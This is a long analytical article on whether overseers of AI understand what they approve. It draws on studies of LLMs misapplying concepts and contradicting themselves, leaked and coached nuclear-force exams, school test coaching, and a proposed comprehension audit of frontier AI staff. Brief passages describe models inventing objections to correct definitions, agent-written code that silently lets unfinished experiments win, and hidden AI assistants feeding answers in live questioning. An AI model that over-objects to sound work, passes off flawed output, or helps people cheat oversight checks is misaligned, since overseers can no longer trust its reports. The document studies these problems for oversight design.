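Not all of these failures show a lack of understanding. Some of the game theory tasks required a model to build a three-by-three payoff table with an exact number of outcomes that meet a condition, which takes a lot of calculation as well as a grasp of the concept. Two models failed every generation task in game theory, while no model failed more than 27% of those on psychological biases. In the classification task on biases, models judged whether the writer of a Reddit post showed a particular bias. The right answer was the majority view of three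 experts, and a model could reasonably disagree with some of those judgments.

The study also had no human comparison group. Mancoridis and colleagues describe failures that they say a person who understood the concept wouldn't make, but these examples don't show how often people would fail the same tasks.

Adding a few application questions to the definition didn't solve the problem. In a simulation, the researchers also required a model to classify several examples correctly before they checked whether it could classify ten more correctly. Longer tests improved the results only modestly. Getting all ten right is a demanding standard, though, since a model with 90% accuracy would do so only about 35% of the time.

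### Models that reject their own examples

A model that misapplies a concept might be applying a consistent but mistaken version of it, or different versions at different times. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to write five examples and five non-examples of each concept. In a separate conversation, they showed each model what it had written and asked whether it was an example of the concept. They defined incoherence as the rate at which these answers disagreed with the original labels, again doubled so that 1 means no better than guessing.

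The average score was 0.22, which means models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time. GPT-4o did so 32% of the time. The reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did much better, with o3-mini contradicting itself in under 2% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 2%. But DeepSeek-R1 failed 52% of the editing tasks, which shows that a model can be almost perfectly consistent and still be wrong.

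In another version of the test, models wrote new questions related to a benchmark question they had answered correctly. They answered the new questions, then graded both those answers and versions in which they had deliberately introduced an error. Their grades differed from the expected grades about 31% of the time. One model correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked the answer wrong. An assistant that made this mistake while checking an AI-prepared verdict would reject good work.

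### Evidence from later models

The models in the 2025 study are long out of date, so its failure rates shouldn't be applied to current ones. Later studies have repeated parts of the test on newer models, but none described here repeats all four tasks.

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 491 concepts. They adjusted agreement for chance, so 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect agreement. Models scored 0.89 when judging their own valid examples and 0.67 on their own invalid ones. With two possible answers, a model therefore contradicted itself on about one in 18 valid examples and one in six invalid ones. Part of that difference may come from a tendency to say yes, which raises scores on valid examples and lowers them on invalid ones. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they can't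 fully separate this tendency from consistency.

The researchers also compared consistency with a set of clinical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. More consistent models tended to repeat more of the mistakes, even after adjustment for medical knowledge. This finding is tentative because the study included only ten models, and within a single model, consistency on a concept didn't predict mistakes about it. Still, it suggests that an employer shouldn't treat an assistant's agreement with itself as a sign that it is right. A model that leaves out when a patient needs urgent care may approve the same omission when it checks its own advice.

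Newer models can also have trouble judging definitions. Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, took 4,618 definitions from an international standard and made a subtly false version of each by deleting a phrase or swapping key words. All five models were better at rejecting the false definitions than at accepting the correct ones, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Most models looked for reasons to object or even invented them. Claude Opus 4.6 instead often noticed a problem and accepted the definition anyway.

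Two smaller results concern whether models can apply what they describe. In *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026), models worked on problems about firms competing over location. GPT-4.1-mini described a correct strategy in roughly 30% of cases but carried one out in only 1 of 135. GPT-5-mini did better, and under one set of instructions it described and carried out correct strategies equally often, in 26% of cases. Both are small models, and 26% is a low score for either skill. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested frontier models on rules with three nested exceptions and found that they could write fluent, legal-sounding justifications that didn't follow the rule's logic.

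### When an assistant vouches for a verdict

Suppose a bank employee must approve or overturn an AI's loan refusals and asks an AI assistant whether each one is sound. The assistant correctly explains that a debt-to-income ratio is a borrower's monthly debt payments divided by monthly income, then says that the loan AI applied the bank's limit properly. The correct definition is weak evidence that the assistant is right about the limit. In the 2025 study, models defined nearly every concept correctly, so a correct definition was little indication of whether a model could use the concept.

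A fluent definition may also make the employee less likely to check the assistant's sums. A colleague who can define a lending term fluently has usually had some training in lending, and so can probably do the sums too. An assistant may have learned the definition and the calculation separately, so its definition doesn't give the employee the same reason to trust its answer.

The bank would learn more by scoring the assistant's decisions on past applications with known answers. These should cover the exceptions in the bank's rules and include sound refusals as well as faulty ones, since most of the models in Ejaz's study objected too readily. An assistant that does well on them has shown that it can apply the rules, whether or not it can define the terms.

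### Restating the reason for a refused loan

The employee, too, can paraphrase an explanation correctly without being able to apply it. Suppose the AI explains a refusal by saying that the applicant earns $4,000 a month and already pays $1,300 of it on her debts. The new loan would add $500, bringing her payments to 45% of her income, above the bank's limit of 40%.

An examiner asks the employee to restate the reason for the refusal. "Her debt payments would take up too much of her income" is a good paraphrase, but the employee could produce it by remembering one sentence. The examiner then changes one fact at a time and asks whether the reason still holds.

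| Question | Right answer | What the memorised paraphrase supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the AI refuse the loan? | Payments would be 45% of income, above the 40% limit | An acceptable answer |
| What if she first pays off a car loan that costs $300 a month? | The reason no longer holds, because payments would be 37.5% of income | A guess |
| What if she first pays off a credit card that costs $100 a month? | The reason still holds, because payments would be 42.5% of income | A guess |
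| What if the bank spreads the new loan over more years, cutting its payment to $250 a month? | The reason no longer holds, because payments would be 38.75% of income | Possibly the wrong answer, since she would be in debt for longer |

An employee who reasons that less debt is better will say that the changes in the second and third questions both remove the reason for refusal. One who just repeats that the applicant's payments are too high will say that neither does. Each gets one question right, so an examiner who asked only one could easily be misled. To answer both correctly without guessing, the employee has to recalculate the ratio and compare it with the limit.

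The last question catches the misreading that the bank's limit applies to the total amount owed. Questions like this work well for people because the examiner can anticipate the mistake.

These questions test whether the employee can apply the AI's stated reason, not whether the reason is a good one. If the AI had overlooked $800 a month from a second job, the true ratio would be 37.5%, and an employee could answer every question in the table correctly while approving a mistaken refusal. To test whether the employee can catch such a mistake, the examiner would need a separate item, such as an application form that lists the second job and a report that leaves it out.

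### Explaining AI-written code before accepting it

Medicine already uses restatement as a check. In a method called teach-back, doctors ask patients to repeat in their own words what they have agreed to. A review, *Utilizing the "teach-back" method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making*, reports that interactive methods, particularly those with teach-back or feedback, seem to improve patients' understanding more than other methods. In *An evaluation of the process of informed consent*, 88% of research staff said they confirmed that participants understood a study, but most did so with a weaker check, asking if there were any questions, and only 35% said they used teach-back.

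A programming experiment comes closer to the overseer's position, because some participants had to explain an AI's work before they could accept it. Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, gave 78 novices 90 minutes to build a web application for choosing university courses. A third worked without AI, a third used an AI model freely, and a third used the same model but had to pass an "explanation gate" before adding its code to their program.

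To pass the gate, participants had to explain how the code worked and how it handled changes to the application's data. A second AI model graded each explanation from 1 to 5. An answer that only restated the code scored 1, and one that explained cause and effect scored 3, the pass mark. Participants who failed received guiding questions from the grader and tried again.

Sankaranarayanan then switched off the AI and planted a fault in each participant's application. The application now showed a course as added without waiting for the database to confirm it, so the course could vanish when the user refreshed the page. Participants had 30 minutes to find and fix the fault.

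| Group | Repaired the fault | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 18 of 26 | 31% |
| AI without the gate | 6 of 26 | 77% |
| AI with the gate | 16 of 26 | 38% |

Participants seem to have learned well from having to explain the code. They were far more likely to repair it than those who used the AI freely, and their finished applications were of about the same quality.

The gate was much less useful as a test. Everyone in the third group had to pass it to add the AI's code, including the 10 of 26 who couldn't repair the fault. With a group this small, the true failure rate among people who pass could be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. Failing to repair one fault in half an hour also doesn't prove that someone understood nothing, since nearly a third of those who had written their own code failed too.

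Unlimited attempts help to explain why everyone passed. Participants reached the gate 172 times and submitted 412 explanations, an average of 2.4 for each pass. Of the rejected explanations, 62% only repeated the instructions given to the AI or the names of variables in its code. The grader rejected these as paraphrases, but its guiding questions also indicated what was missing. Some participants will have gone back to the code and understood it. Others may have just tried another phrase, as Yudkowsky's student does on learning that "conduction" was wrong. The software recorded scores but not the text of the explanations, so nobody can check which happened.

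The repair task may also make the gate look more effective than it is. Every participant had to explain at the gate how the code handled changes to data, and the planted fault was in that same part of the program. One participant said the gate had made them realise they "didn't actually know why the state was updating" ("state" is the data an application currently holds). A fault in a part of the program that the gate hadn't covered would better test whether explaining the code had taught participants how it worked or only where to look.

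## Leaked and coached exams for nuclear guards and missile crews

People can also pass a comprehension test because they have seen the questions in advance or been drilled on similar ones. Both become more tempting when a career or a contract depends on the result. Two American cases involve people who watch over nuclear weapons or the uranium used to make them. Like the work of AI overseers, their work mostly goes as planned, so their employers rely on tests to learn whether they would cope if something went wrong.

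### Missile crews who wanted perfect scores

The launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana were responsible for 150 nuclear missiles. According to the *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014), they took three written tests a month, each with about 30 questions. The pass mark was 90%, and anyone who failed had to retrain and pass a new test before going back on duty.

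In January 2014, Air Force agents investigating drug use found test answers on officers' phones. *Four 'librarians' at core of nuclear cheating ring* (Burns, 2014) reported that the exams covered "emergency war orders", which are messages about targeting and launching missiles. The sharing ran from November 2011 to November 2013 and centred on four junior officers whom investigators called "the librarians". They sent answers by text message, including a photograph of a classified answer.

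At a Department of Defense (2014) briefing on 15 January, the Air Force implicated 34 of Malmstrom's roughly 190 crew members. By late March the number had grown to 100, and investigators had substantiated 79 of the 88 cases they had reviewed. According to Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired*, 71 of the 79 had sent or received test material, three had asked for it without getting any, and five had known about the sharing but failed to report it.

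Most of these officers probably didn't need help to pass. Deborah Lee James, the Air Force secretary, visited the missile bases and heard that commanders used test scores as the main, and perhaps only, basis for promotion, so officers regarded even 95% as a failure (Department of Defense, *Defense Department Press Briefing in the Pentagon Briefing Room*, 2014). Lowther, a member of the investigation team, says in *A year later* (2015) that nobody cheated in order to pass.

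That standard was almost impossible to meet without cheating. An officer with a 95% chance of answering each question correctly would pass a 30-question test about 94% of the time but get a perfect score only 21% of the time. The chance of three perfect scores in one month is about 1%. A commander who promoted the officers with the most perfect scores would tend to pick those who had been lucky or had the answers beforehand.

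Senior officers also made cheating easier to excuse. The investigation report, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Report links Air Force cheating to flawed leadership* (2014), found that leaders demanded high scores "while tacitly condoning" help for crew members who might fall short. Instructors at the school for new launch officers had "conditioned" students to "expect help on tests" at their first base, according to the Observer-Reporter.

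### What the retest showed

Within 48 hours of the discovery, the Air Force gave crews at all three of its missile bases a new, unannounced test. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *ICBM Force Retakes Nuclear Proficiency Exam* reports that 472 officers took it and 95.6% passed, in line with previous results. The average score was 95%. Testing ran into a second day, so early test-takers could have shared the questions with later ones, but there is no sign of this in the results. About 97% of the first 100 officers passed, compared with 95% of the rest.

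The 34 officers already under suspicion did not take the retest, so it provides no direct evidence of what they knew. But the Air Force had implicated another 58 by the end of January, and most of them had presumably taken the retest before they came under suspicion. If all 58 took it, at least 36 passed, because no more than 22 people failed across the three bases.

At the second January briefing, a reporter asked what the point of the test was if widespread cheating had no real-world impact. One purpose was to find the few officers who didn't know their procedures. At the retest's failure rate, about eight of Malmstrom's 190 crew members would fail if nobody cheated, and they would have to retrain. If those eight had the answers on their phones, they would pass and go on duty without retraining.

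Cheating therefore doesn't prove that someone is ignorant. It stops the test from separating people who know the material from people who don't.

The Air Force also based its confidence in its crews on other checks. Every month, officers had a graded simulator session in which they had to carry out the procedures, not just answer questions about them. The Malmstrom wing had also earned an "excellent" rating in a readiness inspection in November 2013.

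After the scandal, the Air Force began recording only whether officers passed or failed the monthly test, which removed the reason to chase a perfect score. Lowther reports that the Air Force later replaced the test with an extra simulator session in which crews could make mistakes without penalty. Commanders also considered giving missile crews a file of the questions they may face, as the Air Force does for its flying crews. Questions that every crew already has cannot be leaked, and memorising them does little harm if they cover everything the crew needs to know.

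### A test that became a training aid

The Y-12 plant in Tennessee stores bomb-grade uranium. In July 2012, three protesters cut through its fences and defaced the storage building, and guards took hours to respond, according to Security Magazine's *Report Blames DOE for Compromised Security Test at Y-12*. A month later, Energy Department inspectors came to evaluate the guards, partly through a written knowledge test. At about 11 pm the night before the test, an inspector found a copy of it in the patrol vehicle of the guard official escorting him.

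The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) describes how the test leaked. The inspectors had emailed it to B&W, the company that ran the site, to check that the questions were accurate. The email was encrypted and addressed only to "trusted agents", but it contained no instructions to keep the test from the guards. B&W forwarded the test to a manager at WSI, the company that employed the guards. The manager passed it to two WSI officers, and none of the three was a trusted agent.

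One of the officers sent back comments. He then told a supervisors' meeting that he had revised "job knowledge questions", and he emailed them to the shift captains to help prepare the guards. At least two captains forwarded the material, which included the answers, and a lieutenant made copies for the guards.

WSI staff all told the inspector general that nobody had intended to cheat. Supervisors said they thought the questions were a training aid because they resembled those already in use, and that they hadn't noticed the heading identifying the document as a test. The inspector general had no direct evidence of cheating but did not find their account credible. The officer who emailed the captains had warned them that guards shouldn't have the questions "in hand during an audit". He said he had meant only that the material was sensitive. WSI later fired him because it believed he had not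 been fully truthful about a second version of the email, which lacked that phrase.

The guards' employer saw the test in advance partly because federal officials often didn't know enough about guard operations to check the questions themselves. The inspector general recommended relying less on contractors to review tests of their own work. The agency responsible for the site blamed the leak on a contractor official's abuse of the trusted-agent role and did not accept that its own oversight had contributed. WSI later lost its contract at Y-12, according to Oak Ridge Today's *DOE inspector finds no evidence of cheating but questions testimony* (2012).

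Practical exercises had leaked at the site too. An earlier investigation, published in 2004, found that two guards had seen computer simulations of four scenarios from a performance test. Investigators also received reports of similar conduct going back to the mid-1980s.

The inspectors rewrote the written test before any guard took it, so the effect the leak would have had on scores is unknown.

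### Why leaking and coaching need different checks

Leaking gives people the actual questions or answers, while coaching prepares them for likely questions and may not break any rule. A supervisor who notices that every test covers alarms, and drills the guards on alarms while neglecting everything else, has coached them. Guards who received the Y-12 questions as study material might not have known whether they were being coached or given leaked questions.

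An examiner can tell leaking from coaching by giving people two retests. One uses new questions of the same design. The other covers the same subject with a different selection of topics and a different style of question.

| Why scores are high | New questions, same design | Different test of the same subject |
|---|---|---|
| People have the answers | Scores fall | Scores fall |
| People have been coached | Scores hold up | Scores fall |
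| People know the subject | Scores hold up | Scores hold up |

The retest of the missile crews used new questions of a familiar kind. The results are good evidence that most officers didn't depend on leaked answers, but crews coached for the monthly tests could also have done well. Short notice, also a feature of the oral audits proposed for AI researchers, makes leaks less likely but doesn't remove the benefit of months of coaching.

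### Koretz's evidence from schools

The standard way to measure coaching is to compare gains on the familiar test with gains on an unfamiliar one:

share of the gain that carries over = gain on the unfamiliar test ÷ gain on the familiar test

Suppose a training course raises overseers' average score from 60 to 80 on the usual quiz, and from 60 to 65 on an unfamiliar test. A quarter of the gain has carried over, and the rest is specific to the quiz.

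Much of the evidence comes from American schools. Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, studied third-grade pupils in a large, poor urban district where schools were under pressure to raise their published test scores. The district had used one commercial test until 1986 and then switched to another. In 1990 the researchers gave pupils the old test, which teachers no longer had a reason to prepare them for.

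About 750 pupils took both tests. In maths, the median pupil scored at the 67th percentile nationally on the familiar test and at the 51st on the old one, a difference of about seven months of schooling. The gap was 13 percentile points in vocabulary but only four in reading.

The typical school's maths score dropped by about half a school year when the district introduced the new test, partly because that test compared pupils with a stronger national sample. The score had recovered by 1990, but on the old test the typical school scored about four months lower in 1990 than in 1986. A district official who saw only the new test's results would have concluded that maths was improving.

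Pupils might not have tried as hard on a test that didn't count. To check, Koretz and colleagues gave about 135 other pupils a second version of the familiar test, with new questions of the same design. The median scores were within two percentile points of those on the official version. So neither poor effort nor memorised questions are likely to explain much of the gap, although practice on the first version could have hidden a small drop. The result fits the table's description of coaching, since scores barely changed on new questions but fell on a different test.

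The old test might also have covered topics that the district no longer taught. The researchers therefore wrote another test that matched the familiar one in content but included open-ended questions and questions with more than one right answer. They adjusted for its difficulty using pupils in two other districts. The district's pupils scored 15 percentile points lower on this test than on the familiar one in maths, and seven points lower in reading.

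### When preparation produces learning

*Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of this line of research, objects that the evidence is thin and begins with a study of an unnamed district and unnamed tests. Without those names, other researchers can't examine how the tests differed. Koretz and colleagues had promised confidentiality because districts considered the study politically risky. One district withdrew weeks before the researchers were due to test its pupils.

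Supporters of high-stakes testing argue that preparation is good teaching when the test samples broad skills and teachers teach those skills. A pupil who practises fractions because they will be on the test still learns fractions. Researchers can check whether pupils have learned the skills by looking for gains on a test that schools have little reason to coach for. American researchers often use a national assessment that samples pupils across the country, as in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*.

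*Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999) reports that Kentucky's fourth-grade reading scores on that assessment did rise between 1994 and 1998. A researcher found that the rise was just as large after allowing for the exclusion of some pupils with disabilities, which could have inflated the scores. Kentucky had its own state test at the time, so the result shows that real learning can occur alongside such a test, though not that the test caused it.

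### How far this carries over to overseers of AI

High stakes would probably lead overseers to cheat, as they did missile crews. If an employer promotes the overseers with the highest quiz scores, even people who already understand the work have a reason to cheat. Grading the quiz pass/fail would remove that reason, but people who expect to fail would still be tempted.

The questions are also likely to be predictable, because good planted flaws take a lot of work to make and an employer may reuse the same 20 every month. Overseers who have taken the test can then describe the flaws to colleagues, or a trainer can build a course around them.

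The trainer may also have an interest in the result. A company that sells an AI system and trains its customers' overseers benefits when those overseers pass, since a customer with no qualified overseers may be unable to use the product. The customer could ask someone independent to write the test, but that person may know too little about the system. The Energy Department had this problem at Y-12, where the people best able to check the questions worked for the companies under inspection.

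Coaching may leave a larger gap between test scores and the ability to do the job for AI overseers than for missile crews. Missile crews follow standard procedures, so a file of questions could cover most of what they need to know. Overseers have to judge verdicts they haven't seen before, and a memorised list of past flaws may not help them find a new one.

Missile crews seem to have known their work well. Leaked answers would do more harm among AI overseers if fewer of them understand what they approve. The Air Force could also rely on simulator sessions and outside inspections, whereas many employers of overseers would be using a comprehension test because they have no such checks.

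The 16-point gap in maths reflects how teachers prepared young children over several years, so it does not predict the gap for overseers. An employer could measure coaching among its own overseers by having a random half take the training course first. Both halves would then take the usual quiz and a test written by someone who had seen neither the quiz nor the course. If the trained half did much better on the quiz but hardly better on the other test, the course would mostly have taught them how to pass the quiz.

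## A proposal to examine AI researchers on their own projects

Leaks and coaching work because people can obtain or guess the questions, which is harder when the questions are about a project they have just finished. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose examining staff at frontier AI companies, the firms that build the most advanced models, on their own projects. Auditors would pick a piece of research or engineering, much of it perhaps done by AI agents, and question the people responsible. If those people couldn't explain the work, the company would have to hold back every release that depends on it. Lin and colleagues had already argued for a minimum level of understanding, and the audits would add a procedure and a penalty. No company has piloted the scheme.

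### How an audit would work

The auditors, ideally from outside the company, would look for "contributions", which are units of work that change the company's products or beliefs, such as an experiment and its conclusions or a change to how a model is trained. A single contribution may involve hundreds of AI agent runs, and whoever directed the work and accepted the results is accountable for all of it. The auditors would need months of access to the company's code, documents and plans. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a broader proposal, would give auditors that kind of access at all but the lowest of its four levels of assurance.

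Auditors would choose some contributions at random and others because they are important or novel, or show signs of little human attention. They would study the work before telling the people responsible. The team's organisation would then propose who attends a meeting, and the auditors could add anyone who played a material part in the work. The meeting would have to come too soon after the notice for people to learn what they hadn't understood, though Bodkin and colleagues don't give a number of days.

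The meeting would resemble a thesis defence and last up to about 90 minutes. Contributors would explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They could use software, including AI assistants, to find and display parts of the work, but not to analyse it or compose answers. They would have to say when an answer relies on something they learned after finishing, because the auditors want to know what people understood when they approved the work.

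Contributors need a thorough understanding of the design, the code's behaviour and the process they followed, but only good familiarity with the findings and the analysis of results. They don't have to explain why a model behaves as it does any better than the rest of the field can.

| Result | Reason | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Somebody present can answer adequately on each important aspect | None, though auditors may recommend improvements |
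| Conditional pass | A gap in a non-critical part, or one left by a departed colleague | The responsible manager must close the gap by a deadline |
| Failure | One critical gap, or a pattern of gaps in an important part | The company pauses every release that depends on the work, even for internal use, until auditors verify that the gap is closed |
| Unable to assess | The meeting doesn't happen in time | The same pause, until it does |

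A unit that fails repeatedly would lose its authority to release anything and would have to withdraw affected releases. Teams could appeal, but the pause would stay in force meanwhile.

Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the grading with two invented cases, which an AI model drafted and they edited. One describes a team that fails. The team has built a program that runs many training experiments and gives the best resulting model to other teams. AI agents wrote about 70% of the code, a reviewer approved every change, and the code passed the automatic checks. The team leader describes the design well. When the auditor asks what happens to an experiment that stops early, the leader says the program leaves it out of the ranking. The auditor asks to see where, and a colleague finds that the program actually fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs. An unfinished experiment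 could therefore win, and nobody knows whether one has.

In the other case, an engineer reran a test after an odd result, reported only the second run and couldn't justify discarding the first. This team passes because the engineer knew what had happened and what could have caused the odd result. The audit is meant to detect missing understanding, not poor scientific judgement, so a pass wouldn't mean the work is sound. Auditors might disagree about this case, since the engineer couldn't defend a central step in the analysis.

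### Whether people are reading less of the code

As evidence that human attention is declining, Bodkin and colleagues counted the comments that human reviewers left on proposed code changes in 2,135 open-source projects from 224 organisations that develop AI. In early 2024, before coding agents were common, reviewers left 3.96 comments per 1,000 lines. By June 2026, they left 1.82 on changes with no detected AI use and 1.44 on changes with detected AI use.

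Part of the fall in comments per line comes from longer changes. The paper's figures imply that the average reviewed change without detected AI use grew from about 370 lines to 600, while comments per change fell from 1.45 to 1.10. Comments per change therefore fell by about a quarter, and comments per line by more than half. Changes with detected AI use also received about 1.1 comments each in June 2026. The line counts include automatically generated files, which reviewers have little reason to comment on.

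The share of changes that at least one other person reviewed declined less. It stayed near 80% for changes without detected AI use and was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes with it, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted projects by their number of contributors.

Bodkin and colleagues call the decline in comments "suggestive" of reduced attention and say that such measures can't prove good or bad comprehension. A reviewer can understand a change without commenting, or leave small points to an AI reviewer. The researchers could detect AI use only where it left traces, so some of the changes they counted as human work probably involved AI. Open-source projects also differ from the private work of frontier companies.

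Those companies publish figures on automation but not on understanding. Bodkin and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that its Claude models "led" 26% of its research and development work in August 2026. In such work, the AI completes most of a task while a person supervises and approves the output. An audit would try to find out whether that person understands the output.

### How many audits it takes to find a failure

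If a share f of contributions would fail, and auditors examine n of them at random, the chance that all n pass is (1 − f)^n. The chance of finding at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^n

If f is 25%, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding a failure. Bodkin and colleagues call 17 a modest number of audits for a quarter. The same chance takes 44 audits if f is 10%, and 90 if f is 5%.

These figures assume that everyone who should fail does. If a share g of them pass anyway, the failure rate auditors can see drops from f to f(1 − g). With f at 25%, the effect is as follows.

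| Share of those who should fail but pass (g) | Visible failure rate | Chance that 17 audits find a failure | Audits needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 99% | 17 |
| 20% | 20% | 98% | 21 |
| 60% | 10% | 83% | 44 |
| 80% | 5% | 58% | 90 |

A small amount of gaming does little harm, but at 60% the auditors need more than twice as many meetings. Two auditors would hold about two meetings a week at the pace Bodkin and colleagues suggest for a pilot, so they would finish 17 in two months and 44 in five.

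Gaming also makes a clean record less reassuring. After 17 passes in a row, an auditor could be 95% confident that the visible failure rate is below about 16%. If g is 60%, as many as 40% of contributions could still be understood by nobody responsible for them.

More audits help only if attempts to game them sometimes fail. If one hidden assistant reliably gets every team through, auditors could hold 90 meetings and find nothing. Auditors could improve their chances by choosing work that received little human attention, but staff would learn which signs they look for and could have an AI write the review comments and documentation. Outside the random sample, auditors may cancel a meeting if the records suggest that people understood the work, so a team with convincing records could avoid being questioned.

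### Cramming after the notice

Bodkin and colleagues use the term "unrepresentative passing" for passing an audit by cramming or by using AI to help with answers. They offer three defences: a blameless culture, short notice combined with a prepared agenda, and a ban on AI-generated answers that lets auditors fail people they suspect of cheating.

People who cram, unlike people who are coached, may learn how their project works. But they learn it after approving the work, and only because auditors picked it. Suppose a company produces 1,000 contributions and auditors examine 40. If teams study their work only after receiving notice, all 40 may pass while the other 960 remain as poorly understood as before.

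Short notice prevents researchers from cramming only if learning the project takes longer than the notice period. AI assistants probably shorten that time, because an assistant with access to the code can summarise it, suggest likely questions and rehearse the answers with the researcher overnight.

Follow-up questions are a better defence, because a summary is unlikely to cover every detail an auditor might ask about. Some evidence suggests that such questioning reveals more than finished work does. *Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) describes a university course in which an AI examiner questioned 247 students about code they had submitted. Students could use AI to write the code. Each typed answers to three questions about specific lines, and the examiner adjusted the difficulty as they went. It could also ask a transfer question, changing a condition and asking how the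 code would behave.

Students' examination scores barely correlated with the quality of their code, as judged by a separate AI reviewer (−0.07), but correlated moderately with their average grades across the degree (0.42). The examination therefore measured something that the code didn't show, which could have been understanding of the program, general ability or skill at explaining. Sarne and colleagues didn't compare the scores with those of human examiners.

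They warn that an explanation read shortly before the examination can pass for understanding, and they designed the questions to avoid this. But they didn't test whether students who had just read an explanation could still do well. Their students booked a slot in advance and could prepare by studying their own code. Such preparation is harmless in a course, since students still learn from it, but it is a problem in an audit meant to check what people understood beforehand.

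Auditors would also look for evidence from the time of the work, such as a record of why the team chose one design over another. This is more promising than trying to judge from an answer when the researcher learned the material, because a researcher who understood a project six weeks ago may reread the code before the meeting for honest reasons, and then sound much like someone who has just read it for the first time.

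### Hidden help during the meeting

Job interviews provide the best recent evidence on secret AI use in live questioning. In a 2025 survey by Blind, an anonymous networking app, 20% of 3,617 US professionals said they had secretly used AI tools in interviews, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Are your job candidates using AI in video interviews?*. Blind's users may not be typical, and people may be more willing to deceive a stranger than an auditor who works alongside them. Tech Times UK's *'It's Like an Autocue'* (2026) reports that 92% of employers in a British survey had suspected or confirmed misconduct during recruitment, but that figure includes unproven suspicions and misconduct other than AI use.

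Built In, a technology jobs site, describes apps that transcribe the interviewer's question and generate an answer for the candidate to read aloud. Some display the answer in a translucent layer over the video call. According to SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, interviewers need special tools to see the newest of these layers on a shared screen. SHRM's account draws on companies that sell assessment products, and those companies stand to gain if the problem looks serious.

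Proving such cheating is difficult. In March 2026 a British tribunal struck a dietitian off the professional register for using AI in a video interview two years earlier. According to the published decision, HCPTS's *Aiwanehi Sandra Aigbokhaevbo* (2026), three interviewers noticed that she answered general questions spontaneously but hesitated on clinical ones, repeated the question several times, then gave fluent textbook answers while her eyes moved from side to side. She denied using AI and said she had been looking at her router because of a bad connection.

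One interviewer had put the written exercise and an interview question into ChatGPT and got answers similar to the dietitian's, but the tribunal didn't consider the similarity clear enough to draw a conclusion. The tribunal relied on the interviewers' notes and on inconsistencies in the dietitian's account. It had to decide only whether AI use was more likely than not.

An auditor might have fewer clues. The dietitian's answers stood out partly because they were too advanced for an entry-level job, but an AI researcher is expected to give expert answers. The audit rules also allow an AI assistant on screen for navigation. If a researcher asks it to find the line that excludes unfinished experiments, it may also explain the line, which would give the researcher most of an answer.

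Auditors could avoid much of this by meeting people in person and giving them a computer with only a code viewer and a plain search function. Bodkin and colleagues don't require either measure. Auditors who did both would still have to check for wearable devices. *PEACE-TEST-PROTOCOL* (2026), a proposal for examination security, cites reports that candidates in South Korea were caught using AI glasses in national examinations, though nobody has measured how common this is.

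Auditors who can fail people on suspicion may fail some who understand their work. Cawley (2026), in *'No recruiting team can talk to thousands of people'*, reports a study in which 90% of recruiters admitted turning away real candidates they had taken for AI. Pauses and repeated questions can also come from nerves or from speaking a second language, and Bodkin and colleagues tell auditors to allow for both. If auditors wrongly failed 5% of teams that understood their work, 17 audits of a company with no real problem would have a 58% chance of producing at least one failure.

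### A blameless meeting with a costly result

Under the proposal, a failed audit must not lead to discipline or count against anyone in a performance review. This removes the motive that seems to have driven the missile crews, whose commanders promoted people based on their test scores. It also makes saying "I don't know" easier.

But a failure would still halt a release. The report would go to the team's managers and the company's leaders, and an executive would have to make sure the team closed the gap. Colleagues waiting for the release would know which team had delayed it. Someone with nothing to fear personally could still cram, or read from a hidden screen, to avoid letting those colleagues down. The company can't remove this pressure without giving up the pause, and without the pause the audit would only be advisory.

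Bodkin and colleagues also expect the prospect of an audit to make staff study AI output more carefully. They cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more. The blameless rule may weaken this effect, because people have less reason to prepare for a meeting that can't hurt them. Auditing work long before its planned release would ease the conflict a little, because a team could then admit a gap and close it without delaying anyone.

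### One person answering for the group

A team passes if at least one contributor can answer adequately on each important aspect. This rule is realistic, because research teams divide their work, but it sets a low standard for each person. Suppose a project has ten important aspects, and each of five contributors has a 40% chance of understanding any given aspect. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one contributor can answer on a given aspect is 1 − 0.6^5, or about 92%. The team then has about a 45% chance of covering all ten aspects, although each member understands only four on average.

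A team like this may contain nobody who sees how the parts fit together. The person who accepted the AI's work may also have done so without understanding it, even if a colleague can explain it well at the meeting. The rule also helps people who cram, because five of them can each study a fifth of the project.

Auditors could reduce these problems without changing the pass mark. They could have the person who accepted the work answer before colleagues help, and they could ask questions that connect parts belonging to different people. The proposal gives them enough freedom over questions and attendance to do both.

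### What a pilot could measure

Bodkin and colleagues want a frontier company to host a pilot of at least 22 audits over about three months. The pilot would take roughly 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, not counting the work of setting up access. Two auditors would grade each meeting separately, with a target of 90% agreement on ratings for each topic.

That target may be hard to reach. *Explain Your Code* describes results from an AI-run oral examination at New York University, reported in *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (2026). Even after the three AI graders had read each other's assessments, only 29% of their ratings matched exactly and about 60% were within one point. Human auditors choosing among three grades might agree more often, but the grading rules are untested. Two auditors could also agree perfectly and both be fooled by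 a well-rehearsed team.

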